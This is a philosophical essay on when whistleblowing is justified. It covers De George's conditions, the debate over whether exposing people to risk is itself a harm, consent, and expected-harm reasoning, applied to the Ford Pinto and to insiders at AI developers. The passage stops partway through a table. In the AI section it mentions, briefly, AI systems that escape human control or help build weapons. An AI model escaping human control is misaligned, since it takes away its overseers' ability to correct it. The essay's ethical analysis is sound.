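# The Serious-Harm Test for Whistleblowing and Low-Probability AI Catastrophe

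## The serious-harm test for whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is the disclosure, by a member of an organisation, of wrongdoing or danger that the organisation has hidden from outsiders. Definitions vary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists five elements that are usually present: the person belongs to the firm, the information is not public, it concerns illegal or immoral activity, the person reports it outside the usual chain of command, and they do so to solve the problem. Tyler Shultz's disclosure had all five. While working for the blood-testing company Theranos, he found that the firm was deceiving regulators and investors about how well its products worked, and he told a state regulator.

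An employee can report to someone inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority, or to the public through the media. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) finds that going to the public raises the most ethical questions, and notes that people often assume whistleblowing needs a justification. The assumption makes sense because the employee usually reveals information that she has promised, or has a legal duty, to keep private.

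The plainest reason against whistleblowing is that it breaks a promise of confidentiality. Most employment contracts contain one, and Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, notes that firms can have respectable motives for it, such as keeping the workings of a product from competitors. Even when breaking the promise is right, it can leave what Novakovic calls "moral residue", such as a debt of apology or compensation. Whistleblowing can also be disloyal to the firm and to colleagues, who may lose their jobs when the story comes out. Delmas (2015) treats leaks of national security information as wrong on their face, though sometimes permissible. Critics argue that such leaks can endanger people, and that the leaker takes over a decision about secrecy that belongs to elected officials.

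Loyalty is the most disputed of these reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ronald Duska holds that employment is an exchange of money for labour and too thin a relationship to create a duty of loyalty. A whistleblower at the Californian nonprofit HomeFirst goes further in a blog essay, *A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* (2016), arguing that an employer who can dismiss people at will and retaliates against dissenters has destroyed whatever loyalty there was. The blogger cites *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (Hoffman and Schwartz, 2015), a commentary on the business ethicist Richard De George, for the conventional view that disloyalty and damage to the firm and its staff both count against a disclosure. The blogger rejects both grounds, and says the damage is small because firms mostly escape with modest fines or none. That may be right about many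 firms, but even without a duty of loyalty, a disclosure would still need a justification, because the promise remains and some secrets can do harm once they are out.

### De George's five conditions

The usual justification is that the employer will otherwise do serious harm. Call this the serious-harm test: an employer's conduct must threaten serious harm to others before an employee may break confidence to reveal it. De George gave the test its best-known form in 1981, in a paper on the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car struck it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the wording. De George offered it as "a rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations, who may go public with information about a product's safety if three conditions hold:

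1. "the harm that will be done by the product is serious and considerable";
2. they "make their concerns known to their superiors";
3. if their immediate superiors do not satisfy them, they "exhaust the channels available within the corporation", up to the board of directors.

These make a disclosure permissible. For an engineer to have a moral obligation to go public, De George added two more:

4. the engineer has "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that he is right and the company's policy is wrong;
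5. there is "strong evidence" that publicity "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

The two additions limit what morality can demand of someone who stands to lose a great deal. Theranos's lawyers hounded Shultz and his family, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Jeff Morris, who exposed harmful financial advice at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, spent five years pressing the bank and the regulator before he went to the media in 2013. According to Novakovic, the bank fired him, his family left under the financial strain, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. A duty to accept such losses would be hard to defend if the disclosure were unlikely to convince anyone or change anything. Permission to disclose is easier to justify, because the employee chooses whether to make the sacrifice.

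De George widened the scheme in his textbook *Business Ethics*, which went through many editions. The harm may come from a firm's "product or policy", and the people at risk include employees and bystanders as well as users. The evidence must show "a serious and likely danger". Novakovic lists this evidence condition among the conditions of permission, whereas in 1981 it was a condition of obligation. The difference matters for uncertain harms. Under the 1981 version, an employee whose documents would leave an impartial observer in doubt has no duty to speak, but may still be free to. If permission also requires convincing evidence, she must stay silent or look for a different justification for speaking.

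De George also wrote "if", not "only if". Kenyon's *Repercussions and responsibility* follows the philosopher Michael Davis in describing the first three conditions as together supposedly sufficient for whistleblowing to be permissible. A disclosure that fails one of them is therefore not automatically wrong. The textbook wording is a little stricter about internal reporting, but it describes skipping a supervisor as "not clearly justifiable", which is weaker than calling it unjustifiable. So a person who warns of a harm that may never happen could fail the first condition and still have a good case, but she would have to make it on grounds that De George's rule of thumb does not supply.

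### "Will do serious and considerable harm"

The words "serious" and "considerable" set how large the harm must be. Plausibly "serious" covers how badly each victim suffers and "considerable" covers the total harm, though people who use the test seldom separate them. In ordinary corporate cases, much of the argument is about whether a wrong is big enough. *A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* objects that the threshold gives firms too much room, because they can describe each wrong in a larger pattern as minor. Banks, for example, blamed a few individuals or offices for careless credit checks and mass-signed mortgage papers that together contributed to the 2007 financial crisis. The objection is strong if each act must be judged alone, but much weaker if the employee may add up the effects of a whole policy, as the textbook's phrase "product or policy" seems to allow.

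"Will" is harder to interpret. It has to mean something like "will do unless somebody steps in", because De George's fifth condition concerns disclosures that prevent the harm, and a product will not do a harm that somebody prevents. The plain reading, that the harm is certain or close to it, therefore cannot be quite right. On this reading of "will", the first condition is a forecast, and an employee can be more or less confident in it.

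This difficulty is easy to miss in the Pinto case because there were so many cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defect gives each car a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal fire each year, and that two million such cars are on the road. Any one driver is almost certainly safe, but the expected number of fatal fires is 20 a year. If the fires are independent, the chance of a year without any is about two in a billion, so an engineer could accurately say that the car "will do" serious harm. But if a danger can come about only once, and its probability is 1%, there is a 99% chance that it harms nobody, and it would be inaccurate to say that it "will do" serious harm.

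Teachers restating the conditions have tended to loosen their wording. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a classroom exercise about a whistleblower at the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft, states the first condition as a threat of harm. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, keeps "will" for the harm but adds "probably" to the condition about success.

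| Wording given by | The harm | The effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | "will be done" | "will in fact prevent" the harm |
| Novakovic | "will do", with evidence of a "likely danger" | no such condition listed |
| *A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* | "will seriously harm" | "good reason to believe" it will bring change |
| TU Delft | "will" do | "will (probably) prevent the harm" |
| *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)* | "a substantial threat" | "a reasonable chance of success" |

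TU Delft credits De George with the list, but several of its phrases are ones that Kenyon quotes from Davis's restatement, so "probably" may well be Davis's word. The looser versions still show how people use the test, and they differ in meaning. In ordinary speech, a "likely" danger is more probable than not. A "substantial threat" could be far less probable, since most people would call a one-in-ten chance of a dam bursting substantial. None of the versions gives a number, and an employee who thinks the chance of disaster is 10% would pass the test if it required a "substantial threat" but fail if it required a "likely" danger.

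### The four parts of the test

The serious-harm test can be divided into the size of the harm, its probability, its timing, and the difference a disclosure makes, all of which vary independently. A slow leak of a toxic chemical may be certain to injure people, but only decades from now, while a faulty valve may have a small chance of killing a whole shift of workers tonight. A word like "serious" tends to blur these cases, and an employee deciding whether to break a promise needs to know which one she faces.

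Size and probability come from the first condition. De George's own wording does not make timing a requirement. Timing enters through the second and third conditions, since going up the ladder to the board takes months or years and makes sense only if the harm is further off than that. The Hughes exercise goes further, and its version of the fifth condition refers to publicity preventing the "immanent" harm, presumably a misspelling of "imminent". Other writers, including Sissela Bok, treat imminence, the closeness in time of a threatened harm, as a consideration in its own right. This is understandable, because when the harm is near, other remedies have run out and the forecast is usually easier to check. But these are reasons to care about things that tend to accompany nearness, and it is not obvious that the date itself should count.

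In De George's scheme, whether a disclosure will make a difference helps determine whether an employee is obliged to blow the whistle. Some summaries make it a condition of permission instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as one on which an employee may blow the whistle when doing so will prevent harm to society, and Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes a "harm-preventing view" on which the whistleblower must set off a chain of events that actually leads to prevention. Read strictly, this would mean that an engineer who warned of a real defect with good evidence, but was ignored, had no justification for speaking up. That seems too harsh. A fairer standard is what she could reasonably expect the disclosure to achieve, though even that may be modest. The HomeFirst whistleblower raised ten issues and reports that after more than two years only two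 had led to changes, both minor. This is one person's account of one employer, but it is a reason not to assume that publicity fixes things.

When a harm is only possible, a disclosure's effect is a change in the harm's probability. Suppose a disclosure would lower the chance of a disaster from 5% to 4.9%. Its marginal effect is a tenth of a percentage point, so quoting the 5% as though the disclosure would remove all of it overstates the effect by a factor of 50. This distinction matters a lot when many organisations contribute to the same risk, but rarely in product cases, where publicity may lead to a recall that removes most of the danger.

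Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, classes De George's justification as a form of consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results) and traces it to a general principle against harm. If preventing harm justifies the breach, it is natural to ask how great, how probable, how imminent and how preventable the harm is. These questions have a smaller role in theories that rest on something else, such as Davis's, which appeals to the employee's own complicity in wrongdoing.

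Artificial intelligence complicates all four parts. Insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who hold non-public information about an AI developer, have warned of systems that escape human control or that help someone build a weapon. The size of the harm is easy to establish, because a catastrophe, an event that kills or injures very many people, is serious by any standard, and human extinction is the extreme case. Its probability is much harder to establish, because there is no equivalent of a fleet of Pintos from which to count deaths. An insider is likely to have smaller and less direct evidence, such as a poor result on a safety test or a memo showing that managers cut a review short. An impartial observer could accept all of this evidence as genuine, and may well conclude that the company was careless, but still doubt that a catastrophe is likely.

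The timing of the harm is also unpredictable, so an insider cannot easily tell whether there is time to exhaust the internal channels. Those channels may be of little use anyway if the board already knows about the risk and has accepted it. Often the company has broken no law. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of AI companies complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. De George's conditions fit such cases better than definitions that require wrongdoing, because a lawful product can do serious harm. But his conditions were written for a defect that one manufacturer could repair. If several developers are building similar systems, a disclosure that stops one of them may barely reduce the chance of catastrophe.

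## Whether a risk of harm counts as harm

De George's first condition is about harm, and a danger that never comes about does not seem to harm anyone. Suppose an insider knows that an AI company is releasing a model without finishing its safety tests, and nothing bad happens. Did the company do any harm that she could have reported?

Philosophers have mostly used small examples to argue about whether a risk of harm counts as harm, and one example can illustrate all the main views. A man finds a stranger asleep on a park bench. He loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the man walks off. The stranger wakes later and never learns what happened.

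This is a "pure risk", which Rowe defines in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* as a risk that does not lead to the harm it threatens and that the potential victim knows nothing about. The ignorance matters because a sleeper who woke up in time would be terrified, and terror is itself a harm. (Anyone who tells the sleeper afterwards may therefore cause him the only harm he suffers. Public warnings about AI also cause this kind of harm, though it is small if they help to prevent a disaster.) Most people in this debate use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of harm, which says that harming someone means setting back one of their legitimate interests, such as their health or their freedom from coercion.

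### Only the outcome is harm

The case for saying that the man did not harm the sleeper is that the sleeper's life goes exactly as it would have if the man had stayed at home.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, sets out and rejects a more careful version of this argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Perry thinks that people have core interests in things like life, health and dignity, and second-order interests that derive from them. The sleeper's interest in nobody playing roulette with his life is second-order, since it derives from his interest in not being shot. For Perry, only a setback to a core interest is a harm. Placani replies that Perry assumes his conclusion by stipulating that the risk sets back no core interest. This seems a little unfair, because Perry accepts that a risk can also frighten or degrade someone, and his claim is about the risk apart from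 those effects.

Tort law, which makes wrongdoers compensate their victims, is mostly consistent with Perry's view. Adar and Perry (2023, a different Perry) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that regulators have no good moral basis for focusing on risk in the sense of a statistical frequency, and that imposing such a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime if liability requires harm.

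The best objection to the view that harm lies only in outcomes is that it makes too much depend on luck. Placani imagines a woman who aims at her mother, intending to kill her, and gives up only because a car blocks her view. Placani argues that if harm lies only in outcomes, we have little to say about a perpetrator who got lucky. But we can still say that the daughter acted very wrongly. The objection shows that something besides outcomes matters, but harm could still lie only in outcomes.

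An insider who accepts the outcome view can still warn of a danger while it lasts. De George's test concerns harm that "will be done", and a chance of future deaths is a reason to act even if the chance itself hurts nobody. But she cannot count people's exposure as harm already done. If the company has withdrawn the model and the danger has passed, she has no harm to report or prevent. If the model is still in use, her case depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which raises the earlier problem with the word "will".

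### Exposure to risk as a harm

If exposing people to a risk is itself a harm, that problem seems to go away, because a company that releases a dangerous model certainly exposes people to the risk of a catastrophe, even if it never causes one.

The best-known defence of this view is Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). As Rowe reports her argument, people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes such a risk on them damages that interest and leaves them worse off. She also argues that, other things being equal, people prefer not to have a chance of being harmed, and that thwarting a preference harms the person who has it. She means objective risk, which is the frequency with which acts of this kind lead to injury. The sleeper's risk was one in six, and he would surely have preferred no risk.

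Rowe objects by asking when the harm takes place. In his own example, a lottery machine draws one of twenty balls and fires a gun at a man if it draws number 13, but the argument also applies to the revolver. There is no risk before the man spins the cylinder, and once it has stopped, the round is either in line with the barrel or it isn't. A guardian of the sleeper's interests who could predict perfectly that the gun would click without firing would pay nothing to stop the man from pulling the trigger. If exposure to risk were a harm in itself, it would be worth paying something to prevent it.

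One could answer that no real guardian knows that much. Rowe thinks this turns the risk into a fact about our ignorance, and he uses a second case to show why that fails. In it, the man has loaded a blank by mistake. He reasonably believes there is a one-in-six chance of killing the sleeper, but there is no chance, and his belief cannot set back the sleeper's interests.

Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* defends the view by changing the definition of risk. It defines the probability of an event as the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have given the best obtainable information. Risk in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone actually believes, much as the temperature can make it unsafe to go for a run whether or not the runner has looked at a thermometer. In Rowe's example, if a perfect prediction is possible, then the probability of a shot was zero all along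 and the sleeper was never at risk, so the example cannot show that real risks are harmless.

This answers Rowe but creates serious problems. An ideal reasoner could presumably know that the chamber under the hammer was empty, so the sleeper, who looked like the clearest example of someone at risk, may have run no risk when the man pulled the trigger. An AI insider would find the definition even harder to apply. Failed safety tests give her evidence about what a model might do, but they don't show what an ideally informed reasoner would believe. Rowe similarly says that people usually cannot tell whether, or how far, they are imposing an objective risk.

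Placani offers a different reason for counting some risks as harms. She argues that someone who endangers people without their consent, with the aim of hurting them, treats them as targets and so sets back their interest in dignity, even if they never find out. She calls this a "seed-harm", distinct from any injury that follows. If an injury does follow, it absorbs the seed-harm, so a person who is shot dead does not also suffer a separate harm from having been at risk of death. Rowe replies that the insult would be the same if the gun held a blank, which suggests that the harm comes from the shooter's behaviour and not from the risk.

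Placani's argument has a limit that matters more for AI, which is that AI developers are not trying to cause a catastrophe. She contrasts people who aim at harm with the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles on the track to make it more exciting, and who would be devastated if anyone got hurt. She sets such cases aside, while allowing that reckless or negligent risks may also offend against dignity. A developer that releases an undertested model is much closer to the race organiser than to a gunman. (So is the roulette player, if he wants the thrill and hopes for a click.)

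Most writers on the subject doubt that a risk of harm is itself a harm. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends an account based on people's desires, much like Finkelstein's, and describes it as widely unpopular.

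Even if Finkelstein is right, an insider may not gain much. De George requires the harm to be "serious and considerable", so the insider has to know how large the harm of being exposed to the risk is. If it shrinks with the probability, a tiny chance of death does each person only a tiny harm, and the sum over eight billion people is just the expected harm. If it doesn't shrink, every driver seriously harms every pedestrian he passes. Calling the risk a harm lets the insider say that the company is harming people now, but she still needs a probability to show that the harm is serious.

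### Wronging people without harming them

Many people will feel that the man did something terrible to the sleeper even though it had no effect on the sleeper's life. Stephen Perry and Rowe both allow for this. Wronging someone means violating their rights, or treating them as if they were owed no justification, and neither requires an injury.

The philosopher John Oberdiek argues that people have a right not to be put at risk. As Rowe and Placani explain his view, this right rests on autonomy, which requires a range of acceptable options. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if the walker goes another way. A bullet that passes just beside someone's head restricts their freedom to move, since one step to the left would have killed them. Rowe reads Oberdiek as counting the lost option as a "non-material harm", but someone could accept the right without calling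 the lost option a harm.

Placani objects that the view fails for victims who are not choosing anything. Her example is a gunman firing at a patient in a coma. The sleeper is in much the same position, since he had no options during that hour for the revolver to take away. She also doubts that shooting at people is wrong because it deprives them of a safe step to the left. Both points seem right about the revolver. Oberdiek's account fits AI rather better, because an extinction would reach people wherever they lived, so those who want no part in the risk of an AI catastrophe have no safe option.

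It is also hard to say what the right is based on if the victim loses nothing. In another paper, Bowen describes harmless wrongs as a problem for the dominant theory of rights, which says that a person has a right only if, and because, her wellbeing is important enough to put someone else under a duty. If the click doesn't affect the sleeper's wellbeing, the theory seems to imply that he had no right against it. A plausible reply is that a rule against playing roulette with people protects their lives in general, which can justify giving everyone the right, including those for whom the gun only clicks.

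This view seems the most convincing of the three about the sleeper. It explains why the man deserves blame without claiming that anyone was injured. It also lets an insider report, after a danger has passed, that the company wronged people by risking their lives. But the serious-harm test requires harm, not just wrongdoing. The insider also has to show that the company had no right to take the risk, because a right against all risks from other people would forbid ordinary activities such as driving.

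### Häggström's taxi driver

Consent is one way to separate acceptable risks from wrongful ones. A passenger who agrees to a dangerous ride has little to complain about, unlike the sleeper, whom nobody asked. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses this idea against the heads of AI companies. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift, and asks the passenger and the two relatives travelling with him whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

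Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. In both cases the possible loss is many orders of magnitude greater than the hoped-for gain. He lists three differences. The driver's passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from an AI model. The stakes in AI are vastly higher. And the driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

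The point about permission is the strongest of the three. The missing probability could strengthen or weaken the argument, since the true figure for a given model might be far below 1%. Häggström answers that developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. That demand is reasonable, but it rests on an argument about the burden of proof that the taxi story doesn't supply.

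The example is persuasive largely because the driver's passengers have so little to gain. If one of them were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk might be well worth taking. Some people see AI in roughly this way. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström does not give his own, but he thinks current risks are well above it. He also warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. This could happen without any company exceeding the limit, and an insider who sees only her own employer's decision could easily miss the cumulative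 risk.

Häggström himself points out that three taxi passengers can each have a veto, but if eight billion people had one, nobody could ever build anything that affected them all. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it is misleading to speak of informed consent when some people have no veto, because they cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. This is more workable, but it is very different from giving each passenger a veto, because a passenger outvoted by the other two would still be taken over the gap.

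OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. On the outcome view, the release did none of the harm he feared. His complaint about consent does not depend on the outcome, either here or in his historical example, the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Those who looked into it thought this very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. We now know that ignition was impossible, so in Stefánsson's sense there was no risk. If the test was wrong, it was because the people in charge went ahead without knowing this.

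Unlike arguments from harm, the argument from consent gives an insider a reason to disclose a concealed risk even if disclosure prevents nothing, because people cannot agree or object to a risk they don't know about. The argument is weaker when the public already knows the main facts. AI executives have spoken openly about extinction for years, so another general warning does little to help voters decide whether to accept the risk. A specific fact, such as that a company released a model despite a failed test, helps them much more.

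### Justifications that do not require harm

Michael Davis thinks the problem with harm affects the whole of De George's theory. *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis 1996) argues that this standard theory conflicts with what we know about actual whistleblowers, and that the conflicts are "a flood of exceptions" rather than a few odd cases. In the paradox of "missing harm", people blow the whistle, apparently with good reason, when there is no harm left to prevent. Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified before the presidential commission on the space shuttle Challenger after the disaster. Davis thinks that saying Boisjoly's testimony prevented the harm of a false historical record stretches "harm" until it means little more than "moral wrong". The same criticism applies to calling every wrongful risk a harm.

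Davis bases the duty to disclose on complicity rather than harm. In Jing's summary, employees ought to disclose their organisation's wrongdoing if doing so will keep them from being complicit in it, and complicity is wrong whatever the consequences. Combined with the view that imposing a risk can wrong people, this gives an insider a duty to speak even if nobody ever gets hurt. But the duty applies only to those who contribute to the wrong, so an engineer who trained the model has a reason to speak that an accountant who came across the test results may lack. The theory also does not easily explain why the engineer should speak publicly when she could end her part in any further wrongdoing by resigning quietly.

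Kline's *On complicity theory* (2006) defends the standard theory, arguing that Davis's paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of it or misreadings of cases such as Challenger and the Pinto. Its main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, given how much a disclosure can damage a company's reputation, jobs and share value. This is a good objection, because the public has far more reason to accept such damage for its own safety than to keep an engineer's conscience clean. But safety is not the public's only reason to value disclosure. The public also wanted to know why the shuttle had exploded, and Boisjoly's testimony was valuable for that reason alone. And because De George wrote "if" and not "only if", the missing-harm cases show only that his theory is incomplete, not that it is inconsistent.

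A third approach asks whether a disclosure serves the public interest. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, works it out for people who leak state secrets. He defines the public interest as the interest everyone shares in the conditions that allow people to pursue their own plans, such as human rights and the rule of law. Leaking would remain a crime, but a leaker could escape punishment by meeting three conditions:

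1. she believed, and a reasonable person would have believed, that the information revealed grave wrongdoing that threatened these shared interests, and that disclosing it would do more good than harm;
2. she went public only as a last resort;
3. she took all possible steps to limit the damage.

A leaker who fails the first condition gets no defence, but one who meets it and fails either of the others may still get a lighter sentence. Mixed motives don't count against her. Boot's example is Watergate, where resentment over a missed promotion may have partly motivated a disclosure that clearly served the public.

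This account suits an insider who sees a risk but no injury better than either De George's test or complicity does. The wrongdoing need only threaten the shared interests, the most basic of which is being alive. If she is mistaken, she keeps the defence as long as her belief was reasonable. Probability still matters, because the good she can expect from a disclosure depends partly on how likely the danger is. Boot discusses the objection that junior officials see too little to make this judgment, and replies that many cases of wrongdoing are clear enough even to someone who doesn't know all the facts. His reply works for Watergate, but less well for an insider who has seen one alarming test result and doesn't know what her company did about it.

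Boot's argument does not apply straightforwardly to companies. No electorate chose an AI company's managers, so an insider who overrides them does less damage to democracy than someone who leaks a state secret. But citizens have a special claim to know what their own government does, and a private firm can reasonably keep more secret. The duty to limit the damage applies in both settings. An insider who reveals that a model failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons can name the test and the result without revealing the model's answers.

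## Measuring a risk by its expected harm

If a catastrophe may never happen, an insider needs some way to decide how much the possibility should count. The usual method in economics and safety engineering is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. The result is its expected harm:

expected harm = probability × size

To find a risk's expected harm, one multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. On this reading of the serious-harm test, a risk is serious when its expected harm is large, so a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is as serious as 100 certain deaths. The word "will" in De George's first condition is then much less of an obstacle, because an unlikely harm can pass the test if it is large enough.

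MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* applies this method to AI. For each of 24 risks, 272 experts estimated the probability of harm at five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The five risks with the greatest expected harm included weapons, cyberattacks and false information. False information presumably ranks so high because some harm from it is nearly certain, while an AI-designed weapon is much less likely to hurt anyone but could kill millions. Expected harm is appealing because it puts such different dangers on one scale.

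### What Ford's memo calculated

The Ford Pinto, the car that prompted De George's conditions, is a good place to see the method at work, because the harm was already statistical. In 1973 Ford prepared a memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, which wanted stricter rules on fuel leaks. Mother Jones (1977) printed the memo's estimates of what a change to the fuel system would save and cost each year:

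| | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of modifying cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

The Ford memo associated with the Pinto used figures for vehicles from every manufacturer to argue against a regulation. Its heading refers to a rollover test, whereas the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions, and the car had already been on sale for more than two years. Yet in the popular version of the story, Ford priced its customers' lives and decided to let them burn. Even *1978* (2006), an engineering ethics textbook's chapter on the Pinto recall, describes the memo as a cost-benefit analysis for redesigning the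 car.

Ford took its price for a life from NHTSA, which had put the cost to society of a road death at $200,725. According to the textbook chapter, lost productivity made up $173,300 of this, and the victim's pain and suffering only $10,000. At that price, the change to the fuel system would have cost more than the harm it prevented. Its benefits would have exceeded its cost if a death had been priced at more than about $690,000. An insider can avoid some of the difficulty of pricing lives by counting deaths instead of dollars, but she still has to decide how many expected deaths justify breaking a promise.

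The Pinto's death toll was much smaller than people came to believe. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) gave 500 burn deaths as a conservative estimate. NHTSA found 27 deaths in rear-end collisions with fire between 1970 and mid-1977, but didn't establish how many of those people would have survived without the fire. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on work by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, gives the Pinto 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, slightly fewer than the 7.3 for small cars in general. The Pinto's death rate in rear-end fires was higher, at 2.74 a year per million cars against 2.24 for comparable cars. With two million Pintos on the road, that difference comes to about one extra death a year.

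This comparison would help someone choosing between a Pinto and another small car, but an engineer deciding whether to speak up needs to compare the Pinto as Ford sold it with one with a better-protected tank. *1978* reports that Ford's engineers had estimated the cost of a plastic shield for the tank at 22 cents. Fitting it to two million cars would have cost $440,000, so even at the regulator's price per death, it would have paid for itself by preventing three deaths. A fairly small expected harm can be serious if the company could remove it for almost nothing.

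Publicity did have an effect. NHTSA had turned down a request for an investigation in 1974 because it saw too little evidence, but it opened one within days of the Mother Jones article. In June 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million cars and fitted a plastic shield. A former Ford executive named Copp, who had run the crash-testing programme, later said he had been a major source for the article.

### Many separate deaths or one shared catastrophe

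The memo's 180 deaths are about one for every 70,000 vehicles. If the fires were independent, the yearly total would nearly always have been between 150 and 210. In such cases, the expected harm roughly predicts the actual harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected harm is 82 million deaths, but the actual toll from this risk would be either 8.2 billion or zero. A disease that gives each person an independent 1% chance of dying has the same expected harm, and its actual toll would almost certainly be within 30,000 of 82 million.

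The two may not be equally serious. The best reason to think they are is that each person faces the same 1% chance of death either way, and has just as much reason to want protection from the AI as from the disease. But people often justify using expected values on the grounds that they show the average result over many repetitions, and humanity can go extinct only once. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the figure of 82 million, but not to ignore it, just as someone who will take only one flight in her life still has a reason to choose the safer airline.

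The two cases differ more clearly in the evidence they provide. Penn State reports that Gioia, Ford's former recall coordinator, said he needed "a pattern of failures" before he could act and had to rule out "one-off events". Ford's recall group twice reviewed reports of burning Pintos and found no grounds for a recall. That standard was arguably too demanding even for a car. An insider who applied it to extinction would never speak, because extinction can happen only once. One who did speak might never find out whether she had been right, because if no catastrophe happened, she couldn't tell whether her warning had prevented one.

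### The marginal effect of a disclosure

An insider cannot take credit for all 82 million lives, only for the marginal effect of her disclosure:

expected lives saved = reduction in probability × number of people at risk

Suppose she reveals that her company skipped a safety test, and her disclosure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%. The formula implies that she saves 8,200 lives in expectation. That is one ten-thousandth of 82 million, but about 45 times the yearly deaths in Ford's memo.

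A reduction of one in a million saves 8,200 lives in expectation whether the total risk is 1% or 20%. A higher total may leave more room for improvement, but it doesn't show that this disclosure would improve anything. An insider who argues only that AI is very dangerous has therefore not yet given a reason to disclose.

Häggström does a similar calculation for releasing an AI model. If the release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is about 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. Taken far enough, that practice leads to fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain, modest good. His calculation concerns a decision that the company controls.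 An insider's calculation about disclosure is harder because the effect depends on how managers, regulators and rival companies react.

Some proposed rules are already based on a disclosure's marginal effect on risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a government-run programme to build very advanced AI, describes a proposal by H. Wu that would protect people with a "reasonable belief" that their disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. This test is better than one that requires the danger to be substantial, but it is very permissive if any reduction counts, since a person could reasonably believe that she had lowered the risk by one in a trillion.

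There is very little evidence about how large the effect usually is. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) notes that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist in any field. It describes whistleblower programmes as a potential "force multiplier" for other AI rules, such as export controls on chips, because they help uncover violations. If disclosures mostly work this way, their effect should be larger where a regulator has the power to act, as NHTSA did with the Pinto, and smaller where the company's conduct is legal and no agency is responsible for it. The one-in-a-million figure in this example is invented, and a real insider would have little basis for choosing it over one in a thousand or one in a billion.

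### When a disclosure might backfire

A disclosure can also make a catastrophe more likely. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that people who find a dangerous capability in a model may go public too early if they have no reporting channel they trust, and so alert malicious actors to it. AI executives also worry that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The executives have an obvious interest in saying this, but such a release would be dangerous if it helped a less careful competitor catch up. A leak might also lead managers to stop putting safety concerns in writing.

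There are good reasons to expect benefits too, since a regulator can't respond to a problem it has never heard of. Transformer suggests that insiders may be the only way for outsiders to learn whether companies follow their own voluntary safety standards, and that many dangers could arise while a company is still using a model internally.

Suppose the disclosure either lowers the risk by one in a million or raises it by the same amount. If *q* is the probability that it lowers the risk, the expected number of lives saved is 8,200 × (2*q* − 1).

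| Chance of lowering the risk | Chance of raising the risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8,200 |
| 60% | 40% | 1,640 |
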